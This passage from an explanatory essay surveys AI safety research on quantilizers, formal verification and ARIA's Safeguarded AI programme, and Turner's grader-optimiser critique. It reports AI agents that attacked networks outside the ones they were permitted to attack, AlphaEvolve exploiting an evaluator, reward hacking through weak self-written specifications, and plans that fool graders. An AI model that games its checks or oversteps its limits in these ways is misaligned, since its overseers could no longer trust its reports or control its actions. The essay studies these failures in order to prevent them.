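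Arbital raises a related concern about the long run. If a good future is very unlikely by default, a quantilizer will tend not to reach it, because it avoids making any particular outcome much more likely. This is a serious limitation for people who want a powerful optimiser because ordinary efforts would fail.

### The base distribution

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. In the earlier example, nine of a system's ten outcomes required it to stay switched on, and a maximiser with random goals stayed on nine times out of ten. A quantilizer whose base distribution gives the ten outcomes equal probability does the same, because on average nine-tenths of a randomly chosen top group will be outcomes that require staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical study of this tendency, analyses quantilizers with a uniform base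 distribution along with other decision rules.

A base distribution of human behaviour can do much better. If people in the system's position would accept being switched off 99.9 per cent of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would resist at most 10 per cent of the time. But it is hard to say what such a distribution should contain. A very accurate model of a person might predict their actions with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model is less accurate, much of the variety in its predictions may come from its mistakes. One possible solution is to model the plans a person might think of instead of the one they would carry out.

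MIRI argues that a human base distribution also makes a quantilizer less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. Delegating to a maximiser is a good way to get a high score, but a quantilizer picks at random from the top 1 per cent of human actions, so it will rarely delegate if people hardly ever would. This protection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2015, because programmers now hand work to AI agents every day. If more than 1 per cent of the plans in the base distribution delegate to an agent, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will always delegate.

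### Repeated decisions

Risks add up when a system makes many decisions. If the risk from each decision is limited to 10⁻⁴, the combined limit for 1,000 decisions is 10 per cent. The problem is worse if harm depends on a combination of actions.

In Taylor's example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform and *q* is one-eighth. A quantilizer that treats the games separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only one time in 64, so if all the harm lies in those pairs, the expected harm rises 64-fold. A quantilizer that treats the two games as one decision picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected harm rises only eightfold. In general, *m* separate decisions can multiply the expected harm by (1/*q*)ᵐ, which is a factor of a million for six decisions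 with *q* = 0.1.

In another of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the result as a program after a million minutes. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution. Yet the full sequence could be the code for a dangerous AI, which coin tosses would almost never produce. The example is far-fetched, and Taylor thought that separate decisions would usually be safe, but it shows that the guarantee for one decision doesn't automatically extend to a long series.

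The remedy is to apply *q* to the whole series of actions at once. But an AI agent working on a long task might take thousands of actions, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with length, so the system can rank only a tiny share of them.

### Quantilizing compared with imitation

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer gives a better guarantee than two simpler strategies, copying people and maximising the written score. Carey splits true performance into the written score *U* and an unwritten part *I*. People demonstrate the task, and their behaviour loses at most *k* on average through *I*.

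| Possible values of the unwritten part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never good, possibly disastrous | Quantilize | average *U* of the top fraction − *k*/*q* |
| Possibly wonderful, never worse than −*c* | Maximise or imitate | highest *U* − *c*, or average *U* of people − *k* |
| Possibly wonderful or disastrous | Imitate | average *U* of people − *k* |

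The last row describes a weakness that Taylor had noticed. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good through long chains of events, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. These effects cancel out on average, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful half happens to score higher on *U*, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose a harmful action every time. Its guarantee still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled, but there is no longer any good to offset it.

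In a companion post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey thought the last row was the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could affect the whole future. Some narrower tasks might fit the first row, and Carey wanted experiments to find out which ones.

Carey's experiments used three video games with faulty scores. In the first, a car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to travel without falling but scored points for leaning forward. The third was pinball, where a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In every game, the system that maximised the faulty score got a high score but performed poorly. The car, for example, stayed on the right-hand hill.

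Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they rarely did better than plain imitation, which involves no search. Only the strictest quantilizer in the robot game, with *q* = 0.01, beat imitation by a wide margin. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be one reason, because these quantilizers learned by copying the highest-scoring human attempts. The pinball data contained 380 games, so with *q* = 0.01 there would be fewer than four to copy.

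### Choosing the fraction

Taylor's bound doesn't tell people what *q* to use, since they know neither the rate of hidden harm nor how much of it they should accept. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) suggests setting it by measuring how accurate the score is. The simplest version uses a result of Taylor's. If the score *U* differs from the true value *V* by at most *k* on average over the base distribution, the average difference for a quantilizer is at most *k*/*q*, so

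$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose that scores in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction then has an average score of 1 − *q*/2, and the guarantee is highest when

$$q=\sqrt{2k}$$

If the average error is 0.005, the best *q* is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.90. If the error is a hundred times smaller, the best *q* is 0.01 and the guarantee rises to 0.99. A more accurate score therefore justifies a stronger search. Gillen's own version starts from a probability distribution over possible goals, and its best policy sometimes leaves out the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom.

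This method takes a lot of evidence. Suppose any error in a score would be as large as possible, and people find no errors when they test it on 10,000 ordinary cases. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident only that errors occur in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. In the example above, that justifies a *q* of about 0.024. To justify a *q* of 10⁻⁹ in the same way, they would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ cases without an error.

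Commenters on Gillen's post objected that, in practice, developers will always be tempted to reduce *q* slightly further, because each small reduction brings a gain and seems to do little harm, and that they may discover the danger only after they have gone too far. Gillen agreed, but hoped that people would be less inclined to change a limit that came from measurements than one chosen by hand.

Gillen has since written that most of his work before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), he compares an extreme solution to overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and then fails on new data. He thinks the techniques for dealing with overfitting could also make a system stop instead of carrying out such a solution. A critic replied that people want advanced AI to find clever, unexpected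 solutions, and that no principle separates these from exploits. Gillen answered that an exploit depends on a difference between the written goal and the real one, while a clever solution doesn't. That distinction is clear, but a system can't apply it without some evidence about the real goal.

### Aspiration-based agents

Quantilizers still prefer higher scores. The SatisfIA research project is designing agents that aim to make the expected score equal to a target, called an aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, such an agent can't accept a plan whose expected score exceeds the target.

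At each step, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected scores it could still achieve. If the target lies between them, the agent can take one action with an expected score below the target and another with one above it, then choose between them at random, with the odds set so that the average equals the target. Suppose an agent wants 4 apples, and the market sells them in packs of three. It can walk there and buy one pack with probability 2/3 or two packs with probability 1/3. It could also take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes, and buy two packs if it gets there in time. Both plans average 4 apples.

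Usually many policies meet a target but very few maximise a score, so setting a target lets the designers choose safer policies. They need to do this because a target alone doesn't rule out harmful ones. An agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid such plans, the designers propose general criteria, for example how much an action changes the surroundings. These criteria are also proxies, but the agent has less reason to exploit them if it doesn't maximise them either.

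The project also assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand, because training might produce a maximiser. This excludes a single large network that learns to make its own decisions, the design companies use for most current agents. All these designs rely on the system following its selection rule. A 2024 proposal by Fischer extends random selection to optimisers that people don't trust.

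### Language models

Language models make quantilizers easier to try, because a model trained only to predict human text provides a base distribution that a program can sample from. To approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, the program could generate 1,000 answers and pick one at random from the top ten. A smaller *q* requires more answers, and with *q* = 10⁻⁹ the program would need to generate at least a billion to make a single pick.

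Developers would prefer to train a model to produce top answers directly, but then they would need to know that no bad answer had become more than 1/*q* times as likely. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. *Quantilization*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

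Gui and colleagues tested sampling limits in 2026, and their results support the milder claim that searching less helps when the score is faulty. Aouad and colleagues' advice on how many samples to take resembles Gillen's rule of searching harder only as the score improves. But these experiments measured the quality of answers, and a method can prevent a fall in quality without usefully limiting the chance of a disaster.

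For agents, the base distribution is already a problem. If the base distribution were GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs with open internet access in AISI's exercise, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could guarantee only that the agent would take unsanctioned actions in at most about 29 per cent of runs. With Mythos 5's runs, the limit would exceed 100 per cent and so guarantee nothing. Both agents probably take such actions less often under ordinary conditions. But to guarantee a rate below one in a million with *q* = 0.01, developers would need a base distribution in which fewer than one run in 100 million goes wrong, and a few hundred test runs could not establish that.

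## Formal specifications and proofs of safety

A mathematical proof, unlike test runs, can cover everything a system might do. Some researchers therefore want to prove a system safe before anyone switches it on. They must first specify exactly what the system is allowed to do and how the world will respond, which makes this the most demanding version of the advice to specify inputs carefully.

### When every candidate is safe

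*When can optimization be done safely* argues that people can safely delegate a search when it is legible to them, meaning that they understand the optimisation process, the metric and the candidates well enough to be justifiably confident in the outcome. In the best case, they can prove that every candidate is safe, so it doesn't matter which one the search returns.

The essay's example is fitting a straight line to data. Each candidate is two numbers, a slope and a height. The objective is usually the sum of the squared errors, and a short formula finds the best line. A statistician can be sure the program will return two numbers and do nothing else. It would probably even be safe to buy lines from strangers, because anyone can calculate each line's error, and one honest seller would be enough to supply the best one.

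Training a neural network also fits a formula to data, but the formula may have billions of adjustable numbers. The essay points out that recurrent neural networks, which feed their results back in as inputs, can implement arbitrary programs. Some of those programs are harmful, so nobody can prove that all the candidates are safe.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because whether a candidate is safe depends on what its output controls. If a hospital uses a fitted line to calculate drug doses from body weight, a bad line can kill a patient. A network that nobody understands can do little damage if it only sets the brightness of a lamp. A proof of safety therefore also needs a description of the candidate's surroundings.

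### Safety data sheets

*Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* drafts instructions for optimisers, similar to the safety data sheets that manufacturers supply with hazardous chemicals. It first advises people to avoid optimisation if they can, and otherwise to keep the optimised part of the system as small as possible. For example, a robot may need a trained network to turn camera footage into a 3D model of a room, because programmers can't write that program by hand. An ordinary program may then be able to plan the robot's route. Engineers can compare the 3D model with the real room, which they couldn't do if a single network turned footage directly into movements.

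The next rule is to restrict the candidates before the search begins, preferably with a list of what is allowed. Dantzig restricted foods only after they had appeared on a menu. With an allow-list, he would have started with ordinary foods in ordinary amounts and added others once he had checked them. Forgetting an entry on an allow-list usually means only that the search misses a good answer, while forgetting one on a list of forbidden candidates may lead to disaster. The essay therefore recommends starting with very tight limits and loosening them carefully.

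An allow-list of single actions doesn't guarantee that combinations of them are safe. If a system can choose from 20 harmless commands and issues ten in a row, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences, too many for anyone to inspect. Something other than the optimiser also has to enforce the list. In AISI's exercise, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack, and some agents attacked other networks anyway.

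The essay also recommends formal verification, which means proving that a program has a property for every possible input. A proof can cover all 10¹³ sequences at once, and its axioms show which assumptions must hold.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, extends this idea from ordinary programs to AI systems that act in the world. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, a self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident, but that result could stop being valid if other drivers learned to drive more aggressively around such cars. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

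Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen after each action the system might take.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The world model can be a whole set of models, because people are often unsure how the world works. If *M* is that set and *π* is the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), a typical guarantee is

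$$\max_{m\in M}\;P_m(\text{unacceptable outcome}\mid \pi)\;\le\;\delta$$

where *δ* is the risk that people have agreed to accept. The limit has to hold for every model in the set, including the worst. This allows for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people know the range of possibilities but can't give their probabilities.

Verification doesn't depend on how the AI was made or what it is trying to do. In principle, the approach can therefore be used even with Fischer's untrustworthy Oracle, provided that the verifier approves every output before it takes effect. An untrusted AI can also write the proof. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check it, as with proof checkers in mathematics.

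Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely. They intend this to relieve the pressure to optimise, since a system gains nothing by exceeding a specification it has already met. The system may still have a separate objective, such as low cost, and pursue it by searching among the policies that meet the specification.

### A controller for a power grid

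Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. In an invented and much simplified version, the network only has to keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more electricity than power stations supply and rises when they use less. Every second, the network corrects it by charging or discharging batteries.

Let *x* be the number of hertz above 50, *u* the network's correction and *w* the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The world model is

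$$x_{t+1}=x_t-u(x_t)+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.1$$

The specification is that *x* must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier then has to prove that

$$|x-u(x)|\le 0.4\quad\text{for every } x \text{ between } -0.5 \text{ and } 0.5$$

If this is true and the frequency starts in the safe range, it can be at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 hertz from its target a second later. The same reasoning applies to every following second, so the frequency never leaves the range.

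The verifier can cover infinitely many values of *x* with a finite number of checks if it can bound how steeply the network's output changes. Suppose *u* changes at most three times as fast as *x*, so *x* − *u* changes at most four times as fast. The verifier tests 1,001 values spaced 0.001 apart. Every other value is within 0.0005 of a tested one, so *x* − *u* differs by at most 0.002 between them. If *x* − *u* stays within 0.398 at every tested value, it stays within 0.4 over the whole range. A bound on the slope prevents the kind of exploit AlphaEvolve found, in which it produced functions that misbehaved between the points an evaluator sampled.

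A real grid has thousands of changing quantities, and testing 1,000 values of only ten of them in every combination would take 10³⁰ checks. Ammann suggests using neural certificates instead. These are learned versions of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If every movement takes the marble lower, it can't climb over the rim. An AI can search for a function that decreases with every possible change in the system, and a much simpler program can check that it does.

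The disturbance might occasionally exceed 0.1, so the model will sometimes be wrong. If that happens with a probability of at most *ε* each second, Dalrymple and colleagues show that a system proved safe in the model stays safe for *n* seconds with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an *ε* of one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 per cent for one day and almost zero for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year needs an *ε* of about one in 3 billion. To establish that rate by observation alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to watch the grid for about 300 years without seeing the model fail. Engineers with a good theory of the grid could justify the figure much sooner, but they would still need evidence for the theory. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shorter guarantees, after which the system shuts down or hands over control unless the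 verifier approves it again.

### Mistakes that the proof doesn't catch

Every kind of incorrect input can still enter this design. In each row of the table, the proof is valid but the grid has a problem.

| Input | Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The largest disturbance is 0.15, not 0.1 | The frequency drifts into a range where nobody has checked the network |
| Data | The correction has the wrong sign | The network pushes the frequency away from its target |
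| Description of the surroundings | The network's computer has an internet connection that the model leaves out | The proof doesn't cover what the network does online |
| Constraints | The specification has no limit on cable temperature | The network keeps the frequency steady by overloading a cable |
| Candidates | The permitted actions include cutting off a town | The network balances the grid by cutting off the town |
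| Objective | The cost figure ignores wear on the batteries | The network keeps the grid safe but ruins the batteries |

The sign error would cause trouble fastest. Suppose the network always corrects half the error, so *u* = 0.5*x*. This passes the verifier, since *x* − *u* never exceeds 0.25. But if the batteries respond in the wrong direction, each correction makes the error 50 per cent larger, and an error of 0.1 hertz exceeds 0.5 hertz after four seconds.

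Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dealing with wrong models by using a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when the two differ. Such a monitor would soon detect the sign error, but it would miss the overloaded cable because the frequency would behave exactly as the model predicted. Monitoring therefore helps much more with a wrong world model than with an incomplete specification.

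Optimisation can also remove the margin for error. The network that corrects half of every error would remain safe with disturbances of up to 0.25, although the model allows for only 0.1. But smaller corrections probably cost less, so a search for the cheapest network that passes may find one that lets *x* − *u* reach 0.4, leaving no margin. The verifier accepts both networks. Engineers can put a wider margin in the specification or a larger disturbance in the model, but only up to a point, because no network could pass if the model allowed disturbances above 0.5.

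### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann succeeded him. Her revised plan, from May 2026, describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that verifies what it does.

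ARIA first funded theory. In August 2026 its website listed 22 projects to design the mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs, 15 as active and seven as closed. Other teams work on software tools and on how people can review what AI systems write. In April 2025 the programme added nine teams to work on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

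ARIA then dropped two large parts of the plan, including an £18 million grant to a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the programme needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected ordinary AI companies to develop most of these abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to the software tools.

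ARIA also cut a further round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, though the first-round projects could continue to their planned end. One project team, working on the supply of medicines, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it works. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that AI had advanced faster than the agency expected and that companies had not kept high-risk AI off the market. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

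The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By December 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets included code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. ARIA explains in its call for proposals that teams work in eight-week periods and that a separate group attacks each verified system.

These changes mean that the most contested part of the approach gets less testing than ARIA had planned. They don't show that proofs about physical systems are impossible, since ARIA cancelled the second round for other reasons. The December web page gives no measured guarantee for a grid or any other physical system, although individual teams may have published results elsewhere.

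### Proofs about software

Software is the easiest place to start because a computer nearly always does what its program specifies. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes an American military programme that built verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers failed to break the software.

Such proofs have taken a huge amount of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

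AI may greatly reduce the work of verifying software. Ammann cites a 2025 test of more than 12,000 specifications, in which existing models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data.

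The zlib theorem is useful, but it doesn't require files to shrink, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. People would notice that failure because they can see whether a file has shrunk. In less familiar software, a missing condition like this could go unnoticed.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, then used an automatic method to extract its algorithm as Python code. They proved that the code adds every pair of numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. It shows that people can sometimes replace an opaque network with a program they can verify, but most of what large networks do lacks the exact definition that addition has.

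Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. They recommend proofs about the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory devices. These proofs would again depend on an accurate model of the physical world.

### Modelling the physical world

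Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of rules that a computer could reason with. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about what happens next. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

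Steve Omohundro, who wrote *The Basic AI Drives* and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove. He was answering an objection people sometimes make, that no method can verify every possible program, and he said nobody needs such a method. He also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and the proofs that OpenAI released that year suggest he was roughly right. But better theorem-proving doesn't answer Dickson's point about measurements. Another commenter, who strongly supports writing software with proofs attached, still thought the proposals Dickson criticised were "wildly unrealistic".

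In biology, the choice of specification affects both how feasible a safety proof is and how much protection it gives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make the DNA of certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare text, and a proof seems feasible, but somebody could still make a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious system that assesses whether a given sequence could be harmful, which needs a model of how molecules cause disease. In another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic says that one such proposal would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A list of permitted sequences would avoid the need for this model, but it would exclude most new research.

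Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the general objection. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so critics can examine them. Third, an AI can carry out a complicated takeover plan only if the world is predictable enough, in which case people should also be able to build sufficiently accurate models.

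The last argument is the weakest, because an AI could predict that one plan of attack would succeed without being able to predict the effects of every other action it might take, which a verifier would need to do. The point about explicit assumptions is stronger. If a grid operator publishes its assumption that the largest disturbance is 0.1, an outside engineer can object to it, though people may still remember the guarantee and forget the assumption.

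Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the safety proof to hold in every case. This works for electricity demand, which can't exceed what the wires can carry. For an AI that talks to people, the list would have to include someone following its worst advice. It might then be possible to prove a system safe only if it gave hardly any advice.

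### Defining harm

The grid's specification is one line long because engineers agree on safe frequencies. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a broader requirement, such as never giving harmful advice, is much harder to specify. Goodhart's law applies to any proxy for harm, so the specification for a powerful system may have to be very accurate.

They offer a formal definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and a default value represents what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one.

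Suppose the grid's controller cuts off a street for an hour to prevent a regional blackout. The outcome is worth 0.9, the default is 1, and the only alternative is to let the blackout happen, which is worth 0.3. The cut causes no harm, because the alternative was worse. If the controller could also have started a reserve power station, with an outcome worth 0.95, the same cut is harmful. It becomes harmless again if residents expect occasional cuts and the default is only 0.85. The definition is exact, but somebody has to choose the values, the default and the alternatives, and the result depends on those choices.

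Ammann mentions another possible standard, which compares the chance of harm with the chance if the system did nothing. This is sensible for a warehouse robot but too lenient for a power grid, where doing nothing would soon cause a blackout and even a poor controller would be an improvement.

Defenders reply that most uses don't need a complete definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, where there is none, to 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A handwritten limit on a grid's frequency is level 3. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but requiring that a car doesn't hit one is much easier.

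This is a good answer for cars and grids. A general assistant with broad powers would need something close to level 7. If Yudkowsky is right that a safe wish must include a whole human morality, nobody will write that specification by hand. A system could instead learn the specification from people, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data usually isn't enough to identify a person's preferences uniquely, and that people often can't interpret what a system has learned.

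### Checking the specification

As AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann accepts this and wants tools that help people examine both, for example by showing hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them, and produce situations that satisfy one version but not another. For example, an engineer who saw a simulated grid keep a steady frequency while a cable burned would know what the specification was missing.

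How much this helps depends on how short the specification is compared with the solution. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. For tasks like this, careful people can check the specification even if they could never check the solution. But they can still miss what a short specification leaves out. Dantzig's nutritional requirements were short, and he didn't notice that they lacked a limit on salt until he tasted the broth.

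Using AI to write specifications also creates a risk that the specifications will be weak. If developers reward a system for verified code, and it writes both the code and the specification, it can earn the reward more easily by writing a weak specification. The zlib theorem would be trivial to prove for a program that did nothing. A proof checker would not catch a weak specification. Ammann lists the reliability of the AI systems among the programme's open questions.

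Verification may also face mathematical limits. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simple forms of a system verifying the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Omohundro's reply about general programs applies here too, since engineers can aim for systems that are easy to verify. But they then have to give up systems that are hard to verify, which may include the most capable ones.

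*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that people probably won't accept it in place of generally capable AI, because it would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues hope the cost will fall, since developers could reuse a good specification and its tools for many systems. *Provably Safe AI* goes further and proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, as the law already bans drugs without them. If the critics are right about biology and human behaviour, nobody could meet that standard for a long time, so the rule would in practice prohibit such systems.

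## Agents that do not aim at a grader's score

Formal specifications, reward models and test programs are all graders, used to judge what an optimiser produces. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who had proved that optimal policies tend to seek power, argued in late 2022 that people should stop trying to perfect these graders. He thinks a grader has to be impossible to fool only because of how people choose to design the agent. If the agent itself had the right goals, an imperfect grader would be enough.

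### Two designs Turner would abandon

In the first design, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. The grader might be a person, a simulation of a person, a neural network or a formula. Developers have to build a good grader and then train the actor to aim for high ratings from it. In the second design, developers choose a fixed utility function, which gives every possible result a number, and the agent carries out the possible plan with the highest expected utility.

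Turner's case against both starts with the number of plans. An agent that chooses among *k* actions at each of *T* steps has *k*ᵀ possible plans, so with 10 actions and 100 steps it has 10¹⁰⁰. If one plan in 10⁴⁰ (an invented figure) tricks the grader into giving its highest rating, there are 10⁶⁰ such plans. If developers then repair the grader so well that only a billionth of these still work, 10⁵¹ remain.

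Turner then argues that any realistic grader can be fooled by some plans. In one of his examples, people with enhanced minds spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce, then write down a number. Turner expects that at least one of the many possible plans would damage the minds of the people studying it, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself, and return an error message if he still felt unsure. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure, including the preparation, rates every possible plan soundly. Adding an alarm that rejects suspicious plans doesn't help either, because the alarm becomes part of the grader and has to be just as hard to fool. Armstrong's siren worlds get past an extra check in the same way.

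If developers succeed in making the actor aim for high ratings, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, since those get the highest ratings. A smarter actor will find more of these plans. The second design has the same result without any aim of fooling anyone, because a search through all plans includes those that exploit mistakes in the utility function.

Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as the grader, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he thinks this advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it.

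Turner expects the same failure for simple goals, such as planting flowers or petting dogs. The wishes Yudkowsky describes go wrong because human values are complicated, but picking five flowers is a simple goal, so Turner concludes that the difficulty comes from the design. He allows some exceptions. A grader that gives full marks to one exact sequence of movements and zero to everything else can't be exploited, but whoever wrote it already had the plan. An actor that can only choose from a short list of actions is also fairly safe.

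### What counts as a grader-optimiser

Turner calls the actor in the first design a grader-optimiser. Many readers took this to mean any agent that rates its plans, which would include people. In December 2022, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Turner clarified that an agent is a grader-optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it is optimising.

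His example is a day out with his brother. If he thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds most fun, he uses a rating to choose, but his goal is a good day. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

Under this definition, a grader-optimiser also doesn't have to break into a computer and change its score. The grader doesn't even have to exist, since an agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly.

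Finally, using grades in training doesn't make the trained agent want grades. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each update has the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, *π* for the probability it gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* for the reward. The reward controls how much the update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The agent may never have any idea of the reward, just as a dog can learn to sit without a theory of biscuits. But the formula doesn't rule out an agent that wants reward, since that motive would also lead to rewarded actions and training would strengthen it too.

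### The two children

In Turner's parable, a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school can set his motives directly. She can make him an evaluation-child, who wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a value-child, who wants to work hard and behave well.

At first they act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother, and as the model improves, it reproduces more of her weaknesses. She is attracted to the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that put him near the gym teacher slightly too highly. Evaluation-child starts to work a little less and spend more time around the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he works out her whole rating procedure and finds that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, so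 he no longer has any reason to do his homework.

Value-child has no use for the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work. He can still make mistakes. Turner agreed with a commenter that he might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. In Turner's view, the difference is that value-child isn't looking for plans that he would wrongly approve of. He thinks of a few plans and picks one, so he suffers only mildly from the optimizer's curse.

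Value-child can also reason about his own thinking. If he realised that searching every imaginable plan would turn up one that fooled him, he would avoid that search, because it would lead to less hard work. In a more everyday case, he predicts that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths, so he finds an excuse to leave.

Wei Dai was less reassured. He pointed out that people are roughly like value-child and regularly fall for cults and mad ideologies, including some they invented themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does, and would then encounter just as many dangerous ideas. Turner partly conceded the point about how common such ideas are, but said that most of these cases involve someone else trying to win converts.

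### An agent that makes diamonds

The parable doesn't explain how the mother produces value-child. Turner had sketched an answer for AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about how simple training might produce an agent that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because that goal avoids the complexity of human values but still tests whether people can give an AI a particular aim. The AI doesn't have to make as many diamonds as possible, and for the purposes of the story it doesn't matter if it kills everyone.

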